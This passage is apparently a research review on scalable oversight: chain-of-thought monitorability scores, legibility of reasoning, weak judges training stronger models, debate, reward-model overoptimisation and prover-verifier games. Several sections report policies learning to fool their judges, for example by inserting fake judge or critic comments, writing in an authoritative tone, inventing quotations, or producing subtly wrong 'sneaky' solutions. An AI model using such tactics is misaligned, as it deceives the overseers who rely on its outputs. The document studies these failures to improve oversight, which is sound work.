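Often nobody can label the individual cases. Suppose researchers add a hint to a question and the model gives the hinted answer. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains, the model might have given that answer anyway. A second form of the score, which Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, take from Guan and colleagues, uses overall rates instead. If the model gives the hinted answer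 at rate h₁ with the hint and h₀ without it, the hint must have caused at least a fraction E = (h₁ − h₀)/h₁ of the hinted answers. The monitor gets full marks for sensitivity if it flags that fraction:

g-mean² = min(1, F/E) × √(R₀·R₁)

F is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present. R₀ is the share of responses it does not flag when there is no hint, and R₁ is the share it does not flag when there is a hint but the model gives another answer. For example, if the hint raises the rate of hinted answers from 20% to 60%, E is two-thirds. A monitor that flags half of the hinted answers and does not flag 90% of the responses in each of the other two groups scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68.

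Yan and Hewitt train the policy on a faulty reward instead of using a hint, so the behaviour to detect, Y, is reward hacking. They also use the simple product to score whether the monitor can tell which reward the policy trained on, even when the output contains no hack.

The second form can give a perfect score to a monitor that flags the wrong cases. In the example, 60 of every 100 responses give the hinted answer, and 20 of those might have done so without the hint. A monitor that flags those 20 and 20 of the other 40 gets a perfect sensitivity score, though it has caught only half of the answers that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) attributes the problem to the fact that causation depends on what the same model would have done without the intervention. The score also depends on the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without changing the reasoning.

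*Mutual information* needs no monitor. It measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals:

I(output; reasoning | prompt) = average of log [P(output | prompt, reasoning) / P(output | prompt)]

Anwar and colleagues estimate the mutual information between reasoning and output by sampling several pairs of the two for one prompt. They divide each output's probability after its own reasoning by its average probability after all the sampled reasonings, then take the logarithm of that ratio and divide it by the output's length. Suppose one sample ends in "yes" and the other in "no", and each answer has a 90% chance after its own reasoning and a 10% chance after the other. The average is 50%, so the reasoning supplies log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. But reasoning written in a private code that no person could read might supply just as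 much information. If a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the mutual information is zero, however clear its reasoning.

### Does readable reasoning show what produced the answer?

A reader may be able to follow every sentence of a chain of thought without knowing which sentences affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this gap. They divided responses into steps at blank lines. Before and after each step, they had the model continue from that point 50 times and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original response. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

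advantage = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

In one response to a geometry problem, two steps each suggested there might be an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second uncovered a wrong sign in a point's position and increased that chance from about 52% to 94%.

An estimate from fifty continuations is noisy, so comparing two neighbouring points may miss a jump smaller than about 28 percentage points. Du and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to find stretches over which the probability stayed level, and pooled all the continuations in each stretch. They called a step *consequential* if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points and they could attribute the jump to that step alone. When they checked the selected steps against a separate half of the continuations,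 97–99% qualified again. When they tested each step separately instead, only 10–36% of the results held up.

This method was applied to three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten responses to each of 180 mathematics problems. Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of steps for the smallest model and about 0.5% when that model reasoned at length.

Four language models then tried to identify these steps by reading the question, the correct answer and the whole response. Du and colleagues scored them by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a reader ranks the consequential steps above the others. Random ranking scores about 0.02, and noise in the measurements limits even a perfect reader to about 0.6. The best reader scored 0.065 on problems from the main benchmarks and 0.080 on a separate benchmark.

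Training readers specifically for the task helped much more with wrong responses than with correct ones. These are the results for the smallest model's responses on held-out data from the main benchmarks:

| | Wrong responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers' score | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Truly consequential among the 0.5% of steps ranked highest | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Same share for a perfect reader, given the noise | about 61% | about 72% |

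The contrast may be partly an artefact, because in wrong responses the step that determines the answer is often the one that states it, which makes it easy to pick out. When Du and colleagues instead looked for steps that changed the probability of the *correct* answer, readers performed worse overall, but relative to chance they did at least as well on correct responses as on wrong ones.

A larger trained reader was hardly better than a small one, which suggests that the text contains little of the missing information. This is less surprising because a reader has to know what else the model might have written to predict advantage. For example, a calculation may be essential to a proof and still have zero advantage, because the model would have carried it out in every continuation. The study used small models and machine readers, so people might do better or worse.

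Another of its experiments shows more plainly how readable reasoning can mislead. A model judged 100 personal disputes, with and without a sentence saying that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the sentence to 15% with it, although the arguments were similar in length.

This matters to a monitor trying to learn why a model behaved as it did, but it matters little to someone checking a proof, who can verify each line without knowing how the model found it. A policy could incur a legibility tax and produce answers that are easy to check without helping the monitor understand why it acted as it did.

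### What can distort the comparison

Output length affects both sides of the comparison because longer answers give the policy more room to work and the reader more to check. In Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only run, accuracy fell sharply at around 8,000 steps because solutions reached the maximum length, so a comparison at that point would have understated the tax. Anwar and colleagues control for length by training another policy that they simply reward for a longer chain of thought.

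The tax can be larger when the policy has no private chain of thought, because it then has to solve the problem in the same text that the overseer reads, and any demand for readable prose also restricts its thinking. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) suggests that this could be another main cause of the legibility tax, besides the conflict between correctness and checkability.

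Poor training settings can hide part of the tax if they weaken the correctness-only policy, or exaggerate it if they weaken the overseer-trained policy. In a different comparison of training methods, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that better settings for the baseline cut a published advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that many reported gains shrink against well-tuned baselines. Test conditions also have to match. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) criticises studies that allow the trained model many attempts per problem and the original model only a few.

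The tax is hard to measure on easy tasks, because two policies that solve nearly all of them can't differ much in score. Kenton and colleagues think this is why another team limited its policy's chain of thought to 768 tokens, or word fragments. The limit weakens the policy, which leaves room for improvement, but it also brings back the problem of restricted thinking.

Finally, a model may have an ability that it doesn't show by default. *Elicitation* is any method that draws out such an ability. Kenton and colleagues' policy started slightly below its judge and soon overtook it, which they attribute to the policy's greater latent ability. A policy that overtakes its overseer may therefore be using skills it had before training, and one that scores badly after training may still have skills that training didn't reward.

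### An experiment to separate the three claims

One experiment could test for a ceiling, simplification and appearance together. Researchers would start with hard problems whose answers they know, including some that only advanced methods can solve. They would make several copies of one policy, train one copy with a verifiable reward, and train the others with judges of different strengths. Every copy would get private working, the same amount of training and tuning, and several repeat runs. Researchers would reward one more copy for correctness while keeping its answers the same length as those of the judge-trained copies.

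At regular intervals, the researchers would measure accuracy, the judge's approval and the performance of independent readers. These readers would have about the same skill as the judge but play no part in training. They would see equal numbers of right and wrong solutions of similar length, under a time limit. The three claims predict different results:

| Claim | Accuracy | Judge's approval | Independent readers |
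|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | Levels off near the judge's own accuracy, at a different level for each judge | No specific prediction | No specific prediction |
| Simplification | May be lower than with the verifiable reward | Stays high for right answers | Get better at telling right from wrong |
| Appearance | Stalls or falls | Keeps rising | Approve more wrong answers, if they share the judge's weaknesses |

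Kenton and colleagues' study already has a common starting policy, a verifiable reward and judges of two strengths. To measure the tax, it would still need the independent readers and the control for length. The researchers should report accuracy at the end of training as well as peak accuracy, because nobody can find the peak without knowing the right answers.

After the main training, every copy and the untouched starting model would get the same short course of training on correct solutions. If a judge-trained policy then caught up with the correctness-only policy much faster than the starting model did, its earlier low score would have reflected ability it had but did not use. If it caught up no faster, the judge's training had probably either failed to build the ability or removed it.

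## Does a model trained by a weaker judge stop at the judge's skill?

A model can become more accurate than the weaker judge that trains it. In the clearest test so far, the model's accuracy exceeded its judge's by about six percentage points, but the model then learned to fool the judge and became less accurate. In another study, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they trained, but those models learned to win approval without becoming more accurate. The relative size of the model and its judge is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out.

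### A policy that passed its judge and then fooled it

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems like those of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and less capable model that stayed the same throughout. The model being trained reasoned in private, then wrote a solution for the judge to read. The judge gave eight verdicts on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. This reward did not depend on the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy on held-out validation problems and to train one comparison model with a verifiable reward.

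| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Points above the judge's own 66.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 5.9 |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% | 8.0 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 10.6 |

At their peaks, the policy trained by the judge alone had a capability tax of 4.7 points, and the one trained with a critic had a tax of 2.6. These figures are a little uncertain because the answer-key result comes from a single training run. The judge's 66.7% comes from one attempt per problem, while the reward averaged eight verdicts. A majority vote over eight attempts by the same judge might well score higher, so the policy's lead over the judge may be smaller than it looks.

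With the judge alone, accuracy soon peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had started adding comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all cases by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the policy's steps instead of testing them. Nobody was training the judge, so this change must have come from the text it was reading.

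Tricks like these may spread quickly because they work on any problem. Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a fifth of the data. The policy trained on the answer key did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the policy trained by the judge had a smaller gap in reward between the two sets. They attribute this to the judge making similar mistakes on many questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question.

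Two simple remedies made the problem worse. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster. When the policy had to write short numbered steps, which should be easier to check, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Giving the judge a critic

Debate training adds an opponent that looks for mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had reported that training models to debate helped judges reach correct verdicts. Kenton and colleagues asked instead whether debate training makes a model better at solving problems.

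In their game, Alice writes a solution to a problem. Bob reads both and writes a critique, and the judge then decides whether Alice's final answer is right. If Alice earns r, Bob earns 1 − r. The same model plays both roles under different instructions and learns from both. If Alice submitted the false induction proof that the first n positive integers add up to n(n+1)/2 + 7, Bob would only have to point out that the formula gives 8 for n = 1, and the judge could quickly confirm this.

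Debate kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer, and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This matters more than the two extra points of peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. Debate took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the game stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

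The critic can fool the judge too. Bob, the critic, sees Alice's answer before he writes, and he earns more whenever the judge rejects it, even if it is right. In early experiments without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and Bob won almost every time. Accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work. If Alice loses whatever she writes, her reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so she can't learn from it.

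Limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance, with similar results at each length. The limits also leave Bob little room to explain a subtle error. Even within them, Bob used bold type and capital letters and alleged catastrophic flaws in solutions. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but rarely did so late in training. The researchers tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's first answer when they deploy the model, so what matters is whether Bob's one-sided attacks improve Alice's answers.

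It isn't clear why debate fell short of the 77.3% reached with the answer key, but a further experiment suggests a possible reason. The researchers fixed Alice's solutions and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. A strong model can therefore recognize a wrong answer and still have trouble convincing a weaker model that it is wrong.

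### Weakening the judge further

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. They expected that it could not solve most of the problems on its own. Without a critic, the policy very quickly learned to fool this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the policy's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed it further. With both, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone.

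This is probably the study's best evidence that a trained model doesn't stop at its judge's skill. A judge that could solve few of the problems trained the policy almost as well as one that could solve two-thirds of them, provided it received enough argument. The normal judge gained nothing from the extra round.

The arguments were often poor. In front of the handicapped judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. Arguments may also fail to help a judge below some level of ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a single AI arguing its case, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only if the weak judge's ability was above a certain threshold.

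Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training with the normal judge brought it to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Apparently, it was still easier to earn approval by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer, at least early on.

### Larger judges that taught the policy almost nothing

A policy may also skip the stage of real improvement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. Wang paired these models with eight judges from several model families, making 12 policy–judge pairs. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward was higher when the judge preferred "Yes" more strongly.

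Wang measured accuracy on 200 new problems by having the policy choose its most likely next word at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In no pair did this accuracy rise by more than four percentage points on average at any time during training. It often fell, even as the judge accepted more answers. These are some of the pairs, with a control that used the true answers:

| Policy | Judge | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 |
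|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| 1.5B | True answers | 61% → 65% | no judge |

The Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters can solve about 60% of such problems itself. The smaller policy began well below that level and fell further below it, so a more skilled judge doesn't necessarily raise a policy's skill either.

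The answers that fooled the judges looked ordinary. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer.

In the control, which used true answers in place of the judges' rewards, the bigger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 9.6. The training recipe could therefore improve this policy, which suggests that the judges' rewards were the reason it failed to improve under them. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 5.9. Since even the true answers brought it no detectable gain, its lack of progress under the judges' rewards is weak evidence about the judges, and the falls in accuracy are stronger evidence.

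The problem was not visible in the training data alone. During training, the policies picked their words partly at random, and the accuracy of these sampled answers rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairs. Wang checked four of the rising pairs at step 50. With the 3B judge, for example, the larger policy's sampled accuracy on new problems was 23 points higher than at the start, but its greedy accuracy had risen by only 3.5 points, within the margin of error. Training had mostly made the policy more consistent in giving the answers that were already its most likely ones.

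### The judge's quality or the gap between judge and policy?

Kenton and colleagues describe reward hacking as a problem that gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. On that view, how quickly reward hacking develops depends on the gap in ability between the two models. It may instead depend on the judge's own quality, regardless of the policy. If the gap matters, a judge that is safe today becomes unsafe as policies improve, even if the judge stays the same.

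Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap was

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy)

where logit(p) = log(p/(1−p)), and a larger value means a bigger advantage for the judge. To track how far a judge had been fooled, Wang used the share of wrong answers it accepted, F, compared with the same share at the start, F₀:

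h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers at first and 65% later, h is 0.5, because training has raised the rate by 35 of a possible 70 percentage points.

Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the worse judge had the larger gap, meaning the larger advantage over its policy. In one, the 0.5B policy was paired with the 3B judge, and the 1.5B policy with the better 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger gap (2.40 against 1.49), so the gap explanation predicts that it would hold out at least as long as the 7B judge. But it reached h = 0.5 after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90. The 3B judge was also fooled more late in training, with h at 0.82 against 0.41. The other comparison showed the same pattern.

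Across all 12 pairs, how deeply training fooled the judge had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's quality and −0.30 with the gap. The judge's quality seems to be the better predictor, but the 95% interval for the difference between the correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The evidence is no clearer for the time it took to fool the judge.

Twelve pairs can't settle the question, mainly because they include only two policies. For a given policy, the gap is the judge's quality minus a constant, so the gap and the judge's quality rank the judges in the same order. Only a comparison between the two policies can distinguish the explanations, and any other difference between the policies would confound it. The pairs also reuse the same judges, so they provide less information than 12 independent cases. A better test would pair each judge with many policies of different skill.

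A judge's measured quality before training doesn't fully predict the final h. Three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each paired with the same policy, ended with h at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Of these, the Llama and OLMo-2 judges started with similar AUCs (0.84 and 0.83) but ended at 0.67 and 0.85.

In 11 of the 12 pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy, so the study provides little evidence about the situation Kenton and colleagues tested. The other pair matched a 0.6B Qwen3 judge with the 1.5B policy. Its results gave no sign that the gap matters, but the judge could solve 58.5% of the problems and the policy 61%, so the judge was only slightly weaker.

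### Why one policy improved and the others did not

The Gemini policy surpassed the smaller judge that trained it, while Wang's policies learned nothing from larger judges, partly because the Gemini policy had more to gain. It started slightly below 66.7% and reached 77.3% with the answer key, while the same kind of reward moved Wang's policies by a few points at most. Another difference is that Kenton and colleagues' judge wrote thousands of words before each verdict at the start of training, while Wang's judges answered with a single word.

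*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) suggests that the way a judge works can matter a great deal. The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers and judged them, again on school mathematics. Zhou kept accuracy low by making the policy answer without reasoning. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but only about 20% were right, as before. When told to re-solve each problem, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted only 1.2% of them.

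A judge that works out its own answer independently and accepts only exact matches can approve a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. When Zhou trained a model with such a judge, the model did not learn to exploit it.

But this protection again limits the policy to the judge's skill. If a judge solves 70% of a set of problems and always gives the same answer to the same problem, a policy that copies the judge's answers earns the full reward and is right 70% of the time. A policy that is right 90% of the time can match the judge on at most 80% of the problems, so it earns less. Strong enough training would lower the better policy's accuracy to the judge's level.

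For a policy to become more skilled than its judge, the judge must sometimes accept a correct answer that it would not have found itself. But a judge that can be persuaded of such answers can also be persuaded of false ones. This was true of Kenton and colleagues' judge. At first, correct solutions were apparently the easiest way to persuade it, but the policy later found easier ways. A critic helps by giving the judge the arguments against a new answer while still letting it accept the answer.

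### The same rise and fall in reward models

Researchers had already seen improvement followed by decline in training with human feedback, where they call it *overoptimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured it in 2022. Because human ratings are expensive, the experiments used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on its choices and then used to train a policy or select among its outputs.

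True quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the change in true quality followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is back where it started. The researchers fitted this curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

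Larger reward models allowed more improvement, but the size of the policy made little difference. With a 12-million-parameter reward model, policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best true quality at almost the same distance from their starting points. The larger policy gained less because it was better to begin with, but it did not exploit the reward model more. This weakly supports the idea that the judge's quality matters more than the gap between the judge and the policy. Although both policies were at least a hundred times larger than the reward model, their true quality still rose before it fell.

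The amount of feedback sets a limit of its own. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An overseer compares M pairs of answers. If K is the KL divergence that training may use up, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, the expected gain in true quality is at most

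σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The policy can't do better than pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Doubling the gain therefore requires quadrupling the logarithm, which, ignoring constants, means going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

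This limit holds even if the overseer never makes a mistake, so it isn't set by the overseer's skill. It suggests that training should not move the policy much further than log(pM), because further training mostly exploits gaps in the data. The simplified model unrealistically assumes that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern explained 97–99% of the variation in the results.

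### Students that outdo a weaker teacher's labels

Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that strong models usually beat their weaker teachers even when trained to imitate the teachers' answers, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A ceiling seems much more likely with this kind of training than when the overseer only scores answers that the policy wrote, as in the cases so far. When GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on 22 language tasks.

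The proposed explanation is that the student already knows how to do the task from its original training on text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The teacher's errors may also be hard to imitate. If the student can't predict when the teacher will be wrong, its best guess is the right answer. In line with this, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones.

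A student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would reproduce every error its teacher made and end up at the teacher's level. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, much as it does when a policy trains against a judge for too long. Burns and colleagues reduced this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is discouraging for oversight because reward models do the same task.

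Later theoretical work examines when the student outperforms its teacher. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses small neural networks and, like Burns and colleagues, attributes the gain to knowledge the student had from earlier training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds two regimes. In one, the student outperforms the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. In the other, more labels help, provided the student is large enough.

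Training a student model purely to imitate a weaker teacher can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a 7B student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 problems and a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3%. When they trained the student to match the teacher's word choices, its score fell to about 50%, roughly the teacher's level.

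They then had the student learn from what reinforcement learning had changed in the teacher. For each word the student considers, the reward is

log(teacher's probability after its training) − log(teacher's probability before)

If training raised the teacher's probability for a word from 10% to 20%, the student gets a positive reward for that word, even though the teacher would still usually choose another. A penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point. This method raised the student's score to 63.1%. Because the reward is based on how training changed the teacher, it leaves out many of the limitations the small model already had and keeps the direction of improvement. However, the teacher had learned from verifiable rewards, so the result doesn't show how to supervise tasks that nobody can check.

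Another approach is to train only on the labels that are likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the teacher's internal activity to predict which of the teacher's labels are correct, trains the student on those, and then makes that student the teacher of a still stronger one. The gains built up along the chain. Burns and colleagues had tried a chain without such a filter, which helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on language tasks and none on predicting people's preferences.

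It is unclear how well these results carry over to larger models. The Claude agents that outdid human researchers at this task worked with a 0.5B teacher and a 4B student. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes one of the agents' methods, which estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it using the student's own initial predictions. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the method improved results by half a point, which is within the noise. The student's initial predictions about which reply was better were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they failed to elicit the model's capability because they had it choose between two replies immediately, without reasoning first.

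## How much accuracy does it cost to make answers checkable by a weaker model?

In the best-known measurement, a model trained to write checkable solutions solved roughly 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 80% for a model trained only for correctness. A later study removed almost all of this gap by having one model solve each problem and another rewrite the solution, but it didn't test whether people could check the rewritten solutions.

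### How the prover-verifier game works

The idea comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), who trained two small neural networks together. The verifier was trained to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the more powerful prover was trained to get the verifier to answer "yes", whether or not that was correct.

In one test, a verifier had to decide whether a small picture contained a blue plus sign. It could see only part of the picture, so it relied on the prover for a position to check. The prover learned to send the position of the blue plus if there was one and of the most similar patch if there wasn't, and the verifier learned to reject the similar patches. Even when the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it, the verifier almost never accepted a false claim. Another verifier,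 trained with a prover that always helped, accepted false claims every time.

Kirchner and colleagues adapted this game to language models from the GPT-4 family and to problems like those in GSM8K. Their prover writes a full solution, and a much smaller verifier predicts whether it is correct. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier trains on solutions to problems with known answers, half of them correct and half incorrect, and learns to score the correct ones higher. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
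2. The prover trains on different problems. An instruction tells it at random to convince the verifier with a correct solution (the helpful role) or an incorrect one (the sneaky role). One model plays both roles.
3. The researchers mix the new prover's solutions into the verifier's training data, so that the same tricks are less likely to work again. Both models then restart from their original state.

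OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed between rounds 1 and 3. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 correctly found that Shawna is 9 but gave 5 × 9 as 36. The round 3 solution had correct arithmetic but multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to go back to the question to notice this error.

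The prover's reward combines correctness with convincingness. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's solutions to that problem in the same role. The reward is then

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions, which the verifier scores at 3, 1, 0 and −2, for an average of 0.5. If the first solution is wrong, its reward is −2.5. If the second is right, its reward is 0.5. The last two get −1 each, even if they are right. A wrong solution that scored just above the average would get a smaller penalty than −1. This reward therefore discourages correct methods that the verifier can't follow, which may be one reason for the loss of accuracy.

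Kirchner and colleagues tried a reward that put correctness first and rewarded convincingness only among solutions that fit the role, but the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise which role had written a solution without checking the mathematics. With the reward that worked better, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did only about as well as guessing.

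### What people could judge in 45 seconds

A prover trained only for correctness became the most accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

The researchers tested how well people could check solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover. Excluding four contractors who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from the original model, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the correctness-only training. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

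The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds of the game, and its solutions became easier to judge. By the end, contractors judged them about as well as they judged the original model's solutions. Although no person took part in the training, people could also check the solutions that a small model could check.

Kim and Lee read the final accuracies as about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only prover. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone. These figures imply that the original model solved about 40% of the problems and that the legibility tax was about 20 points.

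In each round, the researchers left about a third of the problems out of the human test because they needed both a correct and an incorrect solution to each problem, and the prover always solved or always failed these. The contractors had the most trouble with problems that the prover couldn't solve reliably, so their results may overstate how often people would go wrong on the full set, though unreliable answers are also the ones that most need checking.

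The answer key is another weak point because it marks a solution as correct if the final answer is right, while the instructions asked contractors to judge the whole solution. A contractor who rejected a right answer because of faulty reasoning would presumably have been marked wrong. Right answers with faulty reasoning may be rare on easy problems, but *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that they can become more common on unfamiliar ones. Its models learned school mathematics entirely from valid derivations, but on problems outside the range of their training, a right answer became progressively weaker evidence that the derivation was valid.

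### How weak can the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, which they measured by the amount of computation used for its initial training:

| Verifier's compute, as a share of the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and weak provers with poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Broadly similar training, in which the helpful prover improved |
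| Equal | Strong provers with poor legibility |

With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to write padding. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with several sentences about the useful concepts it would define, and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. A verifier this limited may be unable to check the solutions at all.

The verifier that was the same size as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. If so, an overseer as capable as the model it oversees isn't automatically a good one, at least when the two have the same weaknesses.

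Within the middle range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the three attacks by newly trained provers succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the attacks kept working for several more rounds.

Raising the verifier's compute about sixteenfold, from a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's, made little difference to the course of training. If the prover converged to the verifier's level, a larger verifier should have produced a more accurate prover. The study also assumes that the verifier could not solve the problems by itself. Both points count against the idea that the verifier's own skill limits the prover's accuracy. They aren't a clean test, however, because the prover's reward also depended on the answer key, which pushed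 the prover towards correct answers throughout training.

In a different experiment, the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, and larger verifiers did lead to higher peak accuracy. In early rounds, the prover eventually fooled the verifier so often that fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. The verifier's quality thus seems to matter more for accuracy when the reward doesn't include an answer key, as it did for the judges that trained policies by themselves.

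*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) also found that a prover helps most when the verifier is neither too weak nor too strong. The verifiers had to decide whether two networks of points and links had the same structure, and could ask the prover questions. The prover made the biggest difference to verifiers that couldn't solve the task alone but could learn to with its help.

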